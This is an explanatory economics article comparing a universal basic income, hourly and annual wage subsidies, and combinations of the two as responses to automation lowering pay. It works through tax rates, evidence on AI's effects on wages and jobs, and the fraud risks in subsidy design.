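# Universal basic income and wage subsidies, alone and combined, as responses to low pay caused by automation

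## Automation, low pay and the basic terms

Universal basic income and wage subsidies are two ways a government can raise the incomes of low-paid workers. A universal basic income (basic income for short) is a regular cash payment to every adult, whatever their income and whether or not they work. A wage subsidy is public money that raises what low-paid workers receive or lowers what they cost to employ, and the government pays it only if they work. The US Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment through the tax system to people with low annual earnings, is a familiar example. Some economists propose a combined scheme, which includes both a basic income and a wage subsidy, usually with each smaller than it would be alone.

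Basic income and wage subsidies both have a long history as remedies for poverty, and automation has given their supporters a newer argument. Green (2023), in *Basic Income and the Labour Market*, summarises the version made by proponents of a basic income. They expect artificial intelligence (AI) and robots either to end paid work as people know it or to leave only low-wage service jobs. The owners of the machines will collect the gains, they argue, and a welfare system built to encourage work will fail, so only cash without a work condition can undo the inequality. Green, who sat on an expert panel that advised British Columbia against centring its support system on a basic income, doubts much of this. The argument also combines two possible outcomes that call for different remedies. A wage subsidy tops up earnings, so it could help people who keep working for low pay but not people left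 without paid work. If low-paid work continues, the choice between the two payments depends on what they cost, how people respond to them and who ends up with the money.

### A worked case

Several Canadian proposals share a pair of numbers: a guarantee of $20,000 a year, roughly the poverty line for a single adult, and a tax-back rate of 50%, meaning that the government withdraws 50 cents of the payment for every dollar the person earns. At earnings of $40,000 the payment has gone. Economists call a guarantee that shrinks in this way a negative income tax. A flat $20,000 for everybody, together with a 50% tax on the first $40,000 of earnings, would leave each person with exactly the same net income, so the case serves for a basic income too. With every other tax and benefit left out, it looks like this:

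| Earnings | Payment left | Net income | Marginal tax rate | Participation tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 50% | – |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | 0% | 33% |

The marginal tax rate is the share of one more dollar of earnings that a person loses to taxes and withdrawn benefits. The participation tax rate is the share of a job's entire pay that a person loses in these ways by moving from no work into the job. If *f(y)* is net income at earnings *y*, the participation tax rate is 1 − [*f(y)* − *f(0)*]/*y*. Someone who takes the $60,000 job loses the $20,000 guarantee and so gains $40,000. The participation tax rate is therefore one third, even though the last dollar earned is not taxed.

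The marginal and participation tax rates can differ widely in real systems. A single adult on social assistance in British Columbia can earn $500 a month without losing any benefit, and after that loses a dollar of benefit for each dollar earned, so the marginal rate jumps from zero to 100%. The participation tax rate is an average, so it stays at zero for the first $6,000 of annual earnings, climbs to nearly 70% and then declines slowly. Supporters of a basic income call this climb the welfare wall. Green compared the current system with the $20,000 scheme, added to the other existing taxes and benefits, and the scheme was not clearly better. It takes more from people earning under $6,000, less from those earning between $6,000 and almost $20,000, and substantially more from those earning above that.

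Such rates can affect how much people work in two ways. A worker who puts in 1,000 hours a year at $15 an hour earns $15,000. Under the scheme in the table, this worker's net income for the same hours is $27,500, and a person who is $12,500 better off can afford to work a little less. This is the income effect, the change in work that comes from being richer, if take-home pay for an extra hour stayed the same. The scheme also cuts take-home pay for an extra hour from $15 to $7.50, because the government takes back half, and this makes the hour easier to give up. The response to this lower pay is the substitution effect. In this example, both effects tend to reduce work.

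A wage subsidy has a substitution effect and an income effect, which push hours of work in opposite directions. Suppose the government adds $3 an hour to the pay of someone who works 1,000 hours at $15 an hour. Each hour now brings in $18, so the substitution effect favours more hours, but the same 1,000 hours bring in $3,000 more than before, so the income effect favours fewer. Theory alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger. The prediction is clearer for the choice of whether to work at all, which economists call the extensive margin. The intensive margin is the choice of how much to work once employed. A person without a job receives none of the subsidy, so on the extensive margin it has only a substitution effect, which draws people into work. A basic income is paid whether or not a person works, so it makes staying out of work more affordable, although it may still increase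 employment where it replaces a benefit that the government withdraws dollar for dollar as earnings rise.

Economists measure these responses as four elasticities: the percentage change in hours or in participation that follows a 1% change in the wage or in non-work income. A single national figure would hide differences between groups. In Canadian estimates that Green cites, the elasticity of hours with respect to the wage is about 0.2 for married women who work few hours, so a 10% raise goes with 2% more hours, and it is near zero for those who work the most hours.

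This analysis uses a model that treats time outside paid work as "leisure" and assumes people always want more of it. Green has good reason to be uneasy with that. Much unpaid time goes into caring for children and relatives. The benefit recipients who spoke to the British Columbia panel often wanted jobs, for the self-respect and company as well as the pay, but the jobs open to them were short-term. They had trouble getting back on to benefits when a job ended. The model leaves out this problem because it assumes people choose their working hours once and permanently.

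### How machines can lower pay and leave jobs standing

Economists who study automation usually start by dividing jobs into tasks. An insurance clerk, for example, reads claim forms, checks them against a policy and talks to customers on the telephone. If software takes over the reading and checking, the clerk may keep the job with fewer tasks, or the insurer may need three clerks instead of five.

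The employer's decision depends on cost. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, point out that the cost at which a machine can do a job puts a ceiling on the competitive wage of a person doing the same job. If software checks claims for the equivalent of $12 an hour, a clerk who only checks claims cannot expect more than $12 for long, and the ceiling comes down as the software gets cheaper. It can come down very far. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms that buy freelance labour on online marketplaces, found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI spending. (The same study adds that this does not show AI replacing labour across the economy.)

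Clerks who lose their jobs to automation, or see their prospects shrinking, mostly look for other work they can already do, such as jobs as receptionists, shop assistants or office juniors. Employers then have more applicants for the same number of openings and can offer lower pay. Wages therefore fall in jobs that have not been automated, and total employment need not change much.

Automation can also raise demand for workers by making things cheaper. If claims cost less to process, the insurer may cut its premiums, sell more policies and need more people to answer the telephone. The size of this effect depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Customers also spend what they save on insurance elsewhere, which raises demand for the workers who supply what they buy. Automation creates new tasks too, such as checking the software's output. When a tool makes workers more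 productive without replacing them, employers ordinarily want more of their labour and pay rises, as *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) describes.

Whether wages fall in the end depends on the balance, and people often lump together three different outcomes. In most of the industrial era, wages and output grew at about the same rate. Progress can also be biased against labour, so that pay grows more slowly than output and labour's share of income shrinks. Korinek and Juelfs note that this has been happening in most countries in recent decades. Pay falls while output rises only in the third case, which they call labour-saving progress in absolute terms. A worker whose pay rises by 1% a year while the economy grows by 3% has a different grievance from a worker whose pay is falling.

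Economists disagree about how far this last case could spread. Green is convinced by the argument that labour as a whole will not lose, because labour is the more fixed factor. Firms can always build more machines but cannot easily increase the number of workers, and gains tend to go to whatever is scarce. Korinek and Juelfs would reply that this holds only as long as production needs people. If machines can replace every kind of labour, firms can add machines instead of people, and the scarcity of workers no longer keeps wages up. In the extreme case, they define labour as economically redundant once the machines that replace it cost less than a person needs to subsist. Much of this dispute can stay open in a discussion of low pay, because pay at the bottom can fall even while average pay rises, and Green accepts that technology could make wages more unequal.

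Green notes that firms choose which technologies to develop and adopt partly based on what labour costs. A basic income that let workers hold out for higher wages would therefore give employers another reason to automate. By the same reasoning, a wage subsidy that made low-paid workers cheaper to employ would weaken that incentive.

### Three situations

"Automation is hurting workers" can describe at least three different situations, and the case for each payment changes from one to the next.

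In the first case, *falling pay*, wages drop but the jobs remain, so employment figures look healthy and the damage shows only in pay. A wage subsidy can reach nearly everyone affected because nearly all of them are in work.

*Job loss* means that automation eliminates positions, so employment falls or people entering the labour market cannot find work. A wage subsidy may save some jobs if it makes a person cheaper than a machine, but unlike a basic income, it pays nothing to people who end up without a job.

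The remaining possibility is a *skill shift*, in which low-skill jobs shrink while high-skill jobs grow. Total employment and average pay may both rise, but workers have difficulty moving from one kind of job to the other. In *Workforce in motion*, a projection by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect something like this in the United States over the next decade. They estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to change jobs. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs, while about 60% of the growing employment is in the two highest-paid fifths. Only about one in seven of the 11 million could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. The consultancy's projections depend heavily on how fast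 firms adopt the technology, but they show how a country could gain jobs overall while many of its low-paid workers are unable to take them. Those workers would then compete for the remaining low-paid jobs, which would again push pay down.

### American wages since 1980

The best-known estimate of automation's effect on American pay comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They sorted workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and place of birth. They then compared the change in each group's wages with how much the group had depended on routine work in industries that later automated. According to the Economics Observatory, they found that automation's displacement of workers from tasks accounted for more than half of the change in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016. Korinek and Juelfs, citing the same research, attribute most of the fall in less-educated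 workers' real wages to automation.

The number concerns why some groups' wages fell behind others', so it does not show what the average wage would have been without automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred much of the automation from declines in labour's share of an industry's income, and such declines can have other causes.

In their separate work on industrial robots, they found that each robot replaced 3.3 jobs across the United States between 1993 and 2007, and 6.6 within the local area where people commute to work. The national figure is smaller because customers and firms elsewhere gain from cheaper goods. Wages also fell, by roughly 0.4% for each additional robot per thousand workers.

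After 2020, however, the gap between high and low wages in the United States narrowed. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew used household survey data to estimate that fast wage growth at the bottom had undone about a third of the increase in the gap since 1980. They attributed this wage growth largely to a tight labour market, in which employers competed for staff and young workers without degrees changed jobs for better pay. In Canada, precarious work (short contracts, part-time jobs and self-employment without staff) also fell during the pandemic, and Green reports that it then stayed near its late-1980s level.

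This shows that strong demand for labour can outweigh automation at the bottom of the pay scale, at least for a few years, and that the trend of 1980 to 2016 will not necessarily continue. It does not refute Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose data stop in 2016, and firms did not stop automating in 2020. It also supports those who would put neither a basic income nor a wage subsidy first. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) cites an essay by Gene Sperling, an adviser to three US presidents, who wants governments to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Sperling prefers maintaining full employment to relying on cash payments, because workers have other offers to turn to when the job market is tight.

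### Pay and hiring since ChatGPT

Robots and earlier software mostly displaced routine work. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write, summarise and answer questions, so concern about automation has shifted to office jobs. Researchers commonly score each occupation by the share of its tasks that these models could do or speed up, then compare what has happened to high-scoring and low-scoring occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

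The strongest evidence for falling pay comes from Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*. They tracked wages in 431 occupations across 37 knowledge-heavy US industries, including finance, information and professional services, from 2018 to 2025. Moving from an occupation at the 10th percentile of AI exposure to one at the 90th was associated with a 4.9% fall in the median hourly wage. They detected no change in employment. A second dataset, built from job advertisements and online career profiles and running to June 2026, showed larger falls of 8.7% in advertised pay and 10.8% in starting pay. This makes sense because employers can lower an offer to a new hire more easily than a current employee's salary. Pay fell by about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, while Azar and colleagues could not distinguish the effect on senior staff from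 zero.

The rate at which workers in exposed occupations moved straight to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. These workers did not drop out of work any more often than before. Their decisions to leave also became less sensitive to pay, so employers can now hold wages down with less risk of losing staff. Economists call this power over wages monopsony. It matters for wage subsidies because an employer with this power may be able to keep part of the public money by paying less. Economists use the term incidence for who ends up better off once wages have adjusted.

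Azar and colleagues measure these falls relative to less exposed occupations, so wages in the exposed ones could still have grown, only more slowly. The pattern remained when they allowed for remote work and for industries' different sensitivity to the business cycle.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide job loss in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used data from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed group 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. The gap arose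 mainly because firms hired fewer young people, while base pay hardly adjusted. It is concentrated where people use AI to do a task outright, and employment has held steady or grown where they use it to assist a worker.

Azar and colleagues find that pay fell while employment held steady, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues find lower employment among young workers and little change in pay. Some of the conflict may come from the samples. The ADP panel follows firms that stayed in business throughout and over-represents large ones. Its base pay data also cover many people hired long ago, so cuts in starting offers would show up slowly. The disagreement remains, however, because the 4.9% fall in pay that Azar and colleagues report also covers existing staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The employment gap for young workers shrinks once they control for education,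 some of it emerged before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Other studies also conflict. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* reports that the investment firm Apollo also concluded that AI affects pay more than job numbers, though Apollo could match only 321 of roughly 800 occupations. The article also cites official US figures showing that jobs fell 0.2% in 18 exposed occupations while total payrolls grew 0.8%. By contrast, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and unemployment did not change. The direction is clearer in online freelancing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that most of them find less demand or lower earnings for writing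 and translation. The effect may be easier to see there because freelancers have no salary that an employer would hesitate to cut.

Call centres offer the closest view of displaced workers crowding into other jobs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after no such falls in the previous 62. In middle-income countries the better-paid office jobs are still growing, yet only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who move reach technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. For most of the workers affected, the skill shift therefore leads to lower pay. The decline coincided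 with the spread of chatbots, but this doesn't prove that they caused it. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employs about 1.9 million people, is still expanding.

The evidence that looks most like job loss concerns American office work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, calculated that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing at their 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has dropped by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers think the cause is mostly weak hiring, with few layoffs, and that they name AI only as a possible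 reason for it. Other possible reasons are higher interest rates and the end of the hiring spree that followed the pandemic. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that the earlier growth would have continued.

Finance, information and professional services have lost jobs on balance for three years, but Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the start of the losses to well before the recent advances in AI. That makes it harder to blame AI, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises the same objection. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, has a fair answer to part of it. Growth in the number of human-resources specialists slowed from 6.6% a year to 1.6%, and other occupations whose work follows rules that people can write down also stalled, while neighbouring occupations that call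 for more judgement kept growing. It is not obvious why a general hiring slump would affect the first group and not the second. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* still judges the evidence on AI's present effects inconclusive, and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

Taken together, the AI data resemble a mild, relative fall in pay more than job loss, although the situation of people seeking their first office job is closer to job loss. The data do not resemble a general disappearance of work. The people affected are not the factory and clerical workers whose wages fell behind after 1980, and many are not low-paid by national standards. A wage subsidy aimed at the lowest earners may miss many of them, because a graduate without a job has no wage to top up and a junior analyst who starts on 10% less may still earn too much to qualify.

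## How a basic income, a wage subsidy and a combined scheme are designed

A wage subsidy that stops at $16 an hour would exclude a junior analyst, but one that stops at $40 might not. Basic incomes vary too. Supporters use the name both for a payment of £4,000 a year on top of most other benefits and for one of €12,000 a year that replaces them. Design choices like these determine whom each payment protects and how much people keep of a raise or the pay from a new job.

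### Choices in a basic income

The most visible choice is the amount. FitzRoy and Jin (2018), in *Basic Income and a Public Job Offer*, describe a modest British basic income of about £4,000 a year after tax. That was roughly the maximum unemployment benefit at the time and less than half the £10,080 poverty line for an adult living alone. In Germany, the economist Thomas Straubhaar has proposed €12,000 a year for every citizen, with a flat tax of 40% or 50% on all income. A family of four would receive €48,000 and, at the higher tax rate, keep half of anything it earned. FitzRoy and Jin expect many such families to cut their working hours drastically.

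The family of four shows why it matters who qualifies and at what rate. The Basic Income Earth Network, an international association of supporters and researchers, defines a basic income as a payment to individuals, so a couple gets twice what a single person gets even though it pays only one rent. FitzRoy and Jin allow a lower rate for children and a higher one for pensioners, to match the existing state pension. They would also limit eligibility to citizens and long-term residents, because a European Union country that paid everyone on arrival could expect many people to move there from other member states.

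The benefits a basic income replaces can matter more than its size. If a $12,000 basic income replaces $10,000 of existing benefits, a person out of work is only $2,000 better off. A British basic income of £4,000 that replaced all targeted benefits would leave many of the poorest substantially worse off, above all disabled people, lone parents and tenants who receive help with their rent. FitzRoy and Jin would therefore keep disability and housing benefits and abolish unemployment benefit and universal credit, the main means-tested payment. They admit that officials would still have to assess people's circumstances, so the scheme would lose much of the simplicity that attracts people to a basic income.

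Governments also have to decide how the amount changes over time. If prices rise by 3% a year and the payment stays at $12,000, it buys about a quarter less after ten years. Linking it to prices prevents this but gives recipients no share of economic growth. Linking it to average wages is normally more generous, but automation could push wages down and shrink the payment just when more people needed it. If the payment were linked to output per person instead, it would grow as machines produced more.

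The remaining choice is whether to pay everyone and tax the money back, or to pay only the net amount. FitzRoy and Jin note that Milton Friedman and James Tobin, economists from opposite ends of American politics, both suggested the second method, the negative income tax. Suppose the payment is *B* and the government taxes all earnings at a flat rate *t*. A person who earns *y* ends up with *B* + (1 − *t*)*y*, and breaks even when the tax, *ty*, equals the payment, which happens at an income of *B*/*t*. With a $12,000 payment and a 30% tax, break-even income is $40,000. Raising the payment to $18,000 at the same tax rate increases it to $60,000.

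As in the Canadian example, a basic income and a negative income tax produce the same net income. Under the first of these schedules, someone who earns $20,000 either receives a basic income of $12,000 and pays $6,000 in tax, or receives a negative income tax payment of $6,000. The timing differs because a basic income is paid before anyone knows the year's earnings, while a negative income tax depends on reported income. Under a negative income tax, a person who loses a job in March may therefore have to wait for a higher payment.

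### Choices in a wage subsidy

A subsidy based on annual earnings treats someone who works 2,000 hours at $8 the same as someone who works 1,000 hours at $16, because both earn $16,000 a year. An hourly wage subsidy can pay the first and not the second, and it responds directly when automation pushes hourly pay down. But whoever runs it must know how many hours each person worked, whereas a tax authority already knows annual earnings.

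The government can pay a wage subsidy to either the worker or the employer. Edmund Phelps, the economist most closely associated with wage subsidies, proposed paying the employer. Glasner and Ozimek, economists at the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, trace his proposal to a 1994 paper, *Low-Wage Employment Subsidies versus the Welfare State*. Phelps's subsidy is largest for the lowest-paid workers and shrinks gradually as the wage rises, rather than ending abruptly at a particular wage.

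A wage subsidy paid to employers makes raises more expensive if it shrinks as wages rise. Suppose employers receive $4 an hour for a worker on $8, $2 for a worker on $12 and nothing at $16. The $8 worker costs the firm only $4 an hour, so firms want more such workers, and competition for them should push their pay up. But a raise from $8 to $12 costs the firm $6 an hour, $4 in wages and $2 in lost subsidy. If the government paid the same subsidy to workers instead, the raise would cost the firm $4, but the worker would gain only $2 because their subsidy would fall by $2.

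In a textbook labour market, a wage subsidy has the same effect whether it goes to the worker or the employer, because wages adjust. A minimum wage limits this adjustment. If the law prevents an employer from paying less than $12 an hour, a subsidy to workers attracts more applicants but does not reduce the cost of hiring them, whereas a subsidy to the employer does. The distinction also matters when a firm is choosing between a person and a machine. If software can check insurance claims for $12 an hour, a subsidy of $3 an hour to the firm lets it pay a clerk $15 an hour at the same net cost as the software. A subsidy to the clerk changes that comparison only if the clerk then accepts lower pay from the firm.

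American governments have often paid employers to hire people, but paperwork has repeatedly made these schemes harder to use. Glasner and Ozimek describe how administrative burden hampered both Job Opportunities in the Business Sector, which offered $3,200 for each young or less educated recruit, and a tax credit for hiring people on welfare. The later New Jobs Tax Credit was not limited to disadvantaged workers. It went to any firm whose employment grew by more than 2% in a year, and covered the first $4,200 of a worker's wages, up to $100,000 per firm. Its replacement again targeted particular groups of workers, this time with vouchers, but few people used it because of the administration and the stigma attached to the vouchers.

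### The Earned Income Tax Credit

The largest American wage subsidy, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), goes to workers and depends on their annual earnings and number of children. Kasy (2018) sets out the 2017 schedule in *Why a Universal Basic Income Is Better Than Subsidies of Low-Wage Work*. For a single parent with two children, the credit grew by 40 cents for each dollar of earnings (the phase-in) until it reached $5,616 at earnings of $14,040. It stayed level up to earnings of $18,340 (the plateau), then fell by about 21 cents for each further dollar (the phase-out), reaching zero at around $45,000.

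The marginal tax rate from the credit alone was therefore −40%, then zero, then 21% as earnings rose. The EITC encourages people to take a job, but it protects them poorly against a fall in hourly pay. If this parent works full time, 2,000 hours a year, and the wage drops from $12 to $8, earnings fall by $8,000 and the credit rises by about $1,190, which makes up only 15% of the loss. If the parent works half time, the same wage cut reduces earnings by $4,000 and also reduces the credit by $1,600, because earnings are still in the phase-in range.

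Glasner and Ozimek also object that the credit arrives once a year, after the worker has filed a tax return, and that its formula is too complicated for most people to know how much an extra shift will add to it. They point out that childless adults get very little, and that in the phase-out, people who move from part-time to full-time work lose some of the credit. Under the 2017 schedule, a parent with two children who goes from 1,000 to 2,000 hours a year at $15 an hour earns $15,000 more but loses about $2,460 of the credit. Glasner and Ozimek's own proposal penalizes raises much more heavily.

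### Topping up the hourly wage

In 2025 Glasner and Ozimek proposed an hourly subsidy that the government would pay to workers in every paycheck. They set a target wage at 80% of the national median for hourly workers. The median was $20 in 2024, so the target is $16. The government would pay 80% of the gap between the target and the employer's wage, provided the employer pays at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

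| Employer pays | Subsidy | Worker receives |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | $7.00 | $14.25 |
| $8.00 | $6.40 | $14.40 |
| $12.00 | $3.20 | $15.20 |
| $15.00 | $0.80 | $15.80 |
| $16.00 | $0 | $16.00 |

If the employer pays *w*, the worker receives *w* + 0.8(16 − *w*), or 12.80 + 0.2*w*. Each extra dollar from the employer raises the worker's take-home pay by 20 cents and reduces the subsidy by 80 cents. Glasner and Ozimek set the subsidy at 80% of the gap so that workers still gain from a raise. If it filled the whole gap, a restaurant worker would take home $16 whether the restaurant paid $8 or $11, and neither side would have a reason to agree on the higher wage. At 80%, the same $3 raise gives the worker an extra 60 cents an hour.

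A worker who trains for a year to move from a $9 job to a $14 job still gains only $1 an hour. The Economic Innovation Group's *How to end low-wage work forever, Part 2* acknowledges that workers keep only 20 cents of each extra dollar from a raise, but denies that the subsidy raises effective marginal tax rates, on the grounds that it never shrinks when people work more hours, take a second job or marry someone with a good income. That is true, and it is an advantage over the EITC, but the marginal tax rate here depends on whether the extra dollar comes from longer hours or a higher wage. A worker on $8 an hour receives $14.40 for an extra hour of work, but loses 80% of a raise because the subsidy shrinks.

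The think tank sees this as an opportunity, because employers could offer better health insurance, pensions or more predictable shifts instead of raises that workers would barely notice. Taxpayers would cover much of the cost. If a firm cuts the wage from $12 to $10 and spends the $2 on health insurance, the subsidy rises by $1.60, so the worker's total pay falls by 40 cents.

### Fake jobs and missing records

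The $7.25 floor is meant to stop fraud. Without it, a restaurant could list someone at $0 an hour for a job with no work. The government would pay that person $12.80 an hour, which is 80% of $16, and the restaurant could take a share. With the floor, the restaurant must spend $7.25 to get a subsidy of at most $7.00. Glasner and Ozimek conclude that fake jobs would be unprofitable, because even a kickback of the whole subsidy wouldn't cover the wage.

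For this to work, the floor must be higher than the largest subsidy. If the median wage is *m* and the floor is *f*, this means *f* > 0.8(0.8*m* − *f*), so the floor must exceed 35.6% of the median. The $7.25 minimum is 36.25% of a $20 median, which barely meets the condition. Ordinary pay growth could lift the median past about $20.40 within a year or so, and the largest subsidy would then exceed the floor because the federal minimum does not rise automatically with wages.

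The argument also has a gap, because it assumes that the worker in the fake job keeps the $7.25. If the worker hands back the whole wage and half the subsidy, the restaurant gets $10.75 for the $7.25 it spent, and each comes out $3.50 an hour ahead for no work. Payroll taxes would take part of this gain, and auditors could check the wage records. The floor cuts the most that a worker and employer can share through this fraud from $12.80 to $7.00 an hour, but inspectors would still have to look for it.

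An hourly subsidy also gives people a reason to misreport hours. Suppose someone works 20 hours a week at $16 an hour, a wage too high to qualify. If the employer reports 40 hours at $8, the government adds $256 a week. The false report can't be detected from annual earnings, because the employer still pays $320 a week.

American payroll records could not support the scheme today, as the Economic Innovation Group accepts. Employers report each worker's pay to the tax authorities once a year, and their quarterly returns give only totals for the whole firm. States collect quarterly wage records for unemployment insurance, but only some of these include hours. The scheme needs hours and wage rates for every pay period, in one standard format, and a way to reimburse employers who pass on the subsidy. Employers could volunteer through their payroll software, which would be quick but would favour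 large firms at first. Alternatively, federal money could pay for rebuilding the states' records, and employers would be reimbursed every quarter. Gig workers would not qualify initially because their hours and employment status are too hard to verify.

Glasner and Ozimek argue that the scheme suits an uncertain future because it expands automatically when low-paid jobs become more common, and because Congress could widen the range of wages it covers. The automatic expansion protects workers well when pay at the bottom falls behind the median, but less well when the median falls too, because the target wage moves with the median. If automation pulled the median down from $20 to $18, the target would fall to $14.40, and the subsidy for someone on $12 would drop from $3.20 to $1.92.

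### Three schemes for one worker

The comparison below is for an adult who works 2,000 hours a year and receives no other benefits. It leaves out the taxes that would pay for each scheme. The combined scheme provides half the basic income, or $6,000, and half the wage subsidy, or 40% of the gap between the worker's hourly wage and $16.

| | $12,000 basic income | 80% subsidy | $6,000 and 40% subsidy |
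|---|---|---|---|
| Income at $12 an hour | $36,000 | $30,400 | $33,200 |
| Income at $8 an hour | $28,000 | $28,800 | $28,400 |
| Loss when the wage falls from $12 to $8 | $8,000 | $1,600 | $4,800 |
| Income after losing the job | $12,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Gain from full-time work at $8 | $16,000 | $28,800 | $22,400 |

At $8 an hour the three schemes leave this worker within $800 of one another, but they protect against different risks. The subsidy makes up four-fifths of the fall in pay but pays nothing once the job is gone. The basic income provides $12,000 a year with or without a job, but it doesn't increase when pay falls. Even at $8, the subsidy pays more than the basic income only if the worker works over 1,875 hours a year, so a few weeks between jobs are enough to make the basic income worth more.

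The schemes differ just as much in how they reward work. Before counting the taxes that fund each scheme, the participation tax rate on the $8 job is zero with the basic income, because the worker keeps all $16,000 of earnings. The rate is −80% with the subsidy and −40% with the combination.

Every figure for the combined scheme is exactly halfway between the other two because the scheme pays half of each benefit. Combining them this way spreads the risk for governments and workers who do not know whether automation will bring lower pay or fewer jobs, but it creates no new protection. The combined scheme could do better than the average of the two only if people changed how much they work or employers changed what they pay, and these calculations assume that neither changes.

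The three schemes also differ in cost. A worker on $20 an hour gets $12,000 from the basic income, nothing from the subsidy and $6,000 from the combination, so the basic income needs much more tax. But none of them offsets a fall in pay above the subsidy's ceiling. An analyst who goes from $30 to $27 an hour loses $6,000 a year under all three.

### Paying only those who work, or everyone

Supporters of wage subsidies generally want to make jobs pay better. Glasner and Ozimek want to reproduce what full employment does for low-paid workers, with plenty of jobs at decent wages, and to draw in people who have stopped looking because the only work on offer pays so badly. They want the subsidy to be indistinguishable from ordinary pay so that nobody sees it as a handout. They object that a basic income is not designed to raise the return to work.

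The economist Scott Sumner gave a different defence of wage subsidies on Econlib in 2018. He reasoned that a basic income would have to be near the poverty line, so people living on it would still struggle to pay for health insurance or a car repair. They would be freer, he argued, if employers had to compete for staff, so that workers could leave a bad employer as easily as shoppers leave a bad grocery store. Sumner would abolish minimum wages and occupational licensing and subsidise low pay. If the market wage for entry-level work is $9, a subsidy of about $6 could raise pay to $14, not $15, because more people would look for work and the market wage would fall to about $8.

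The subsidy would run on a sliding scale: $6 at a wage of $8, $5 at $10 and $4 at $12. Workers would keep 50 cents of each extra dollar they earned, much better than 20 cents. But Sumner's plan has no minimum that employers must pay. If the scale continued in a straight line, a job that paid nothing would receive a subsidy of $10 an hour. Glasner and Ozimek designed their wage floor to prevent this kind of fraud. Sumner concedes that corruption would be a problem, that the scheme probably could not cover the self-employed, and that some people cannot produce anything an employer would pay for. He also leaves room for a basic income later, when robots do most of the work.

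Kasy compares the EITC with a basic income that costs the same and is added to existing public services and unemployment insurance. Kasy argues that a subsidy can be inefficient because it can lead people to take jobs worth less than the time they give up, with the public paying the difference. In Kasy's view, competition for jobs also lets employers pay subsidised workers less, while people with a basic income can turn down a bad offer. Kasy adds that a basic income would let people leave an abusive partner and would give some reward to those who care for children or elderly relatives without pay.

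The efficiency argument favours a basic income only if people with no earnings need support at least as much as the working poor, as Kasy assumes. Voters who think that people who can work should work will not accept that assumption. Kasy also expects a universal payment to last, because programmes that benefit most people, such as Social Security, are hard to abolish. That is plausible for an existing scheme but is a weaker reason to think voters would introduce one, and Kasy describes the EITC as extremely popular. Sumner pointed out that many countries had wage subsidies or public job programmes, while none that he knew of had a basic income.

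### Proposals to combine them

In 2013 the journalist Matthew Yglesias suggested in Slate combining a basic income with a wage subsidy. Everyone would receive a monthly cheque, and the government would abolish the minimum wage. People who could get by without a job would not take a miserable one for very little, so the basic income would act as a flexible minimum wage. Employers could attract staff with high pay, useful training or a pleasant workplace. Yglesias worried that too many people might stop working, so he added a payroll tax that would be slightly negative at low pay, which amounts to a wage subsidy.

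The proposal for a negative payroll tax was a sketch and gave no amounts. Its advantage is that the subsidy is a percentage of what the employer pays, so a fake job at $0 an hour attracts none, whereas a subsidy that fills part of the gap between a worker's wage and a target wage is largest for that job. The disadvantage is that a percentage gives the least money to workers on the lowest wages and shrinks when their wages fall.

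Other writers paired a basic income with public employment. FitzRoy and Jin credit the economist Robert Frank, who in 2014 proposed a basic income far too small to lift a city family out of poverty, along with useful public work for anyone who wanted it, paid below the minimum wage. In 2015, Anthony Atkinson proposed guaranteed public jobs at the minimum wage and a "participation income" for people who did something socially useful. Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght, two leading advocates of a basic income, accept guaranteed jobs only as a modest addition to it. The economist Ugo Colombino has since used household data to simulate combinations of a basic income and a wage subsidy.

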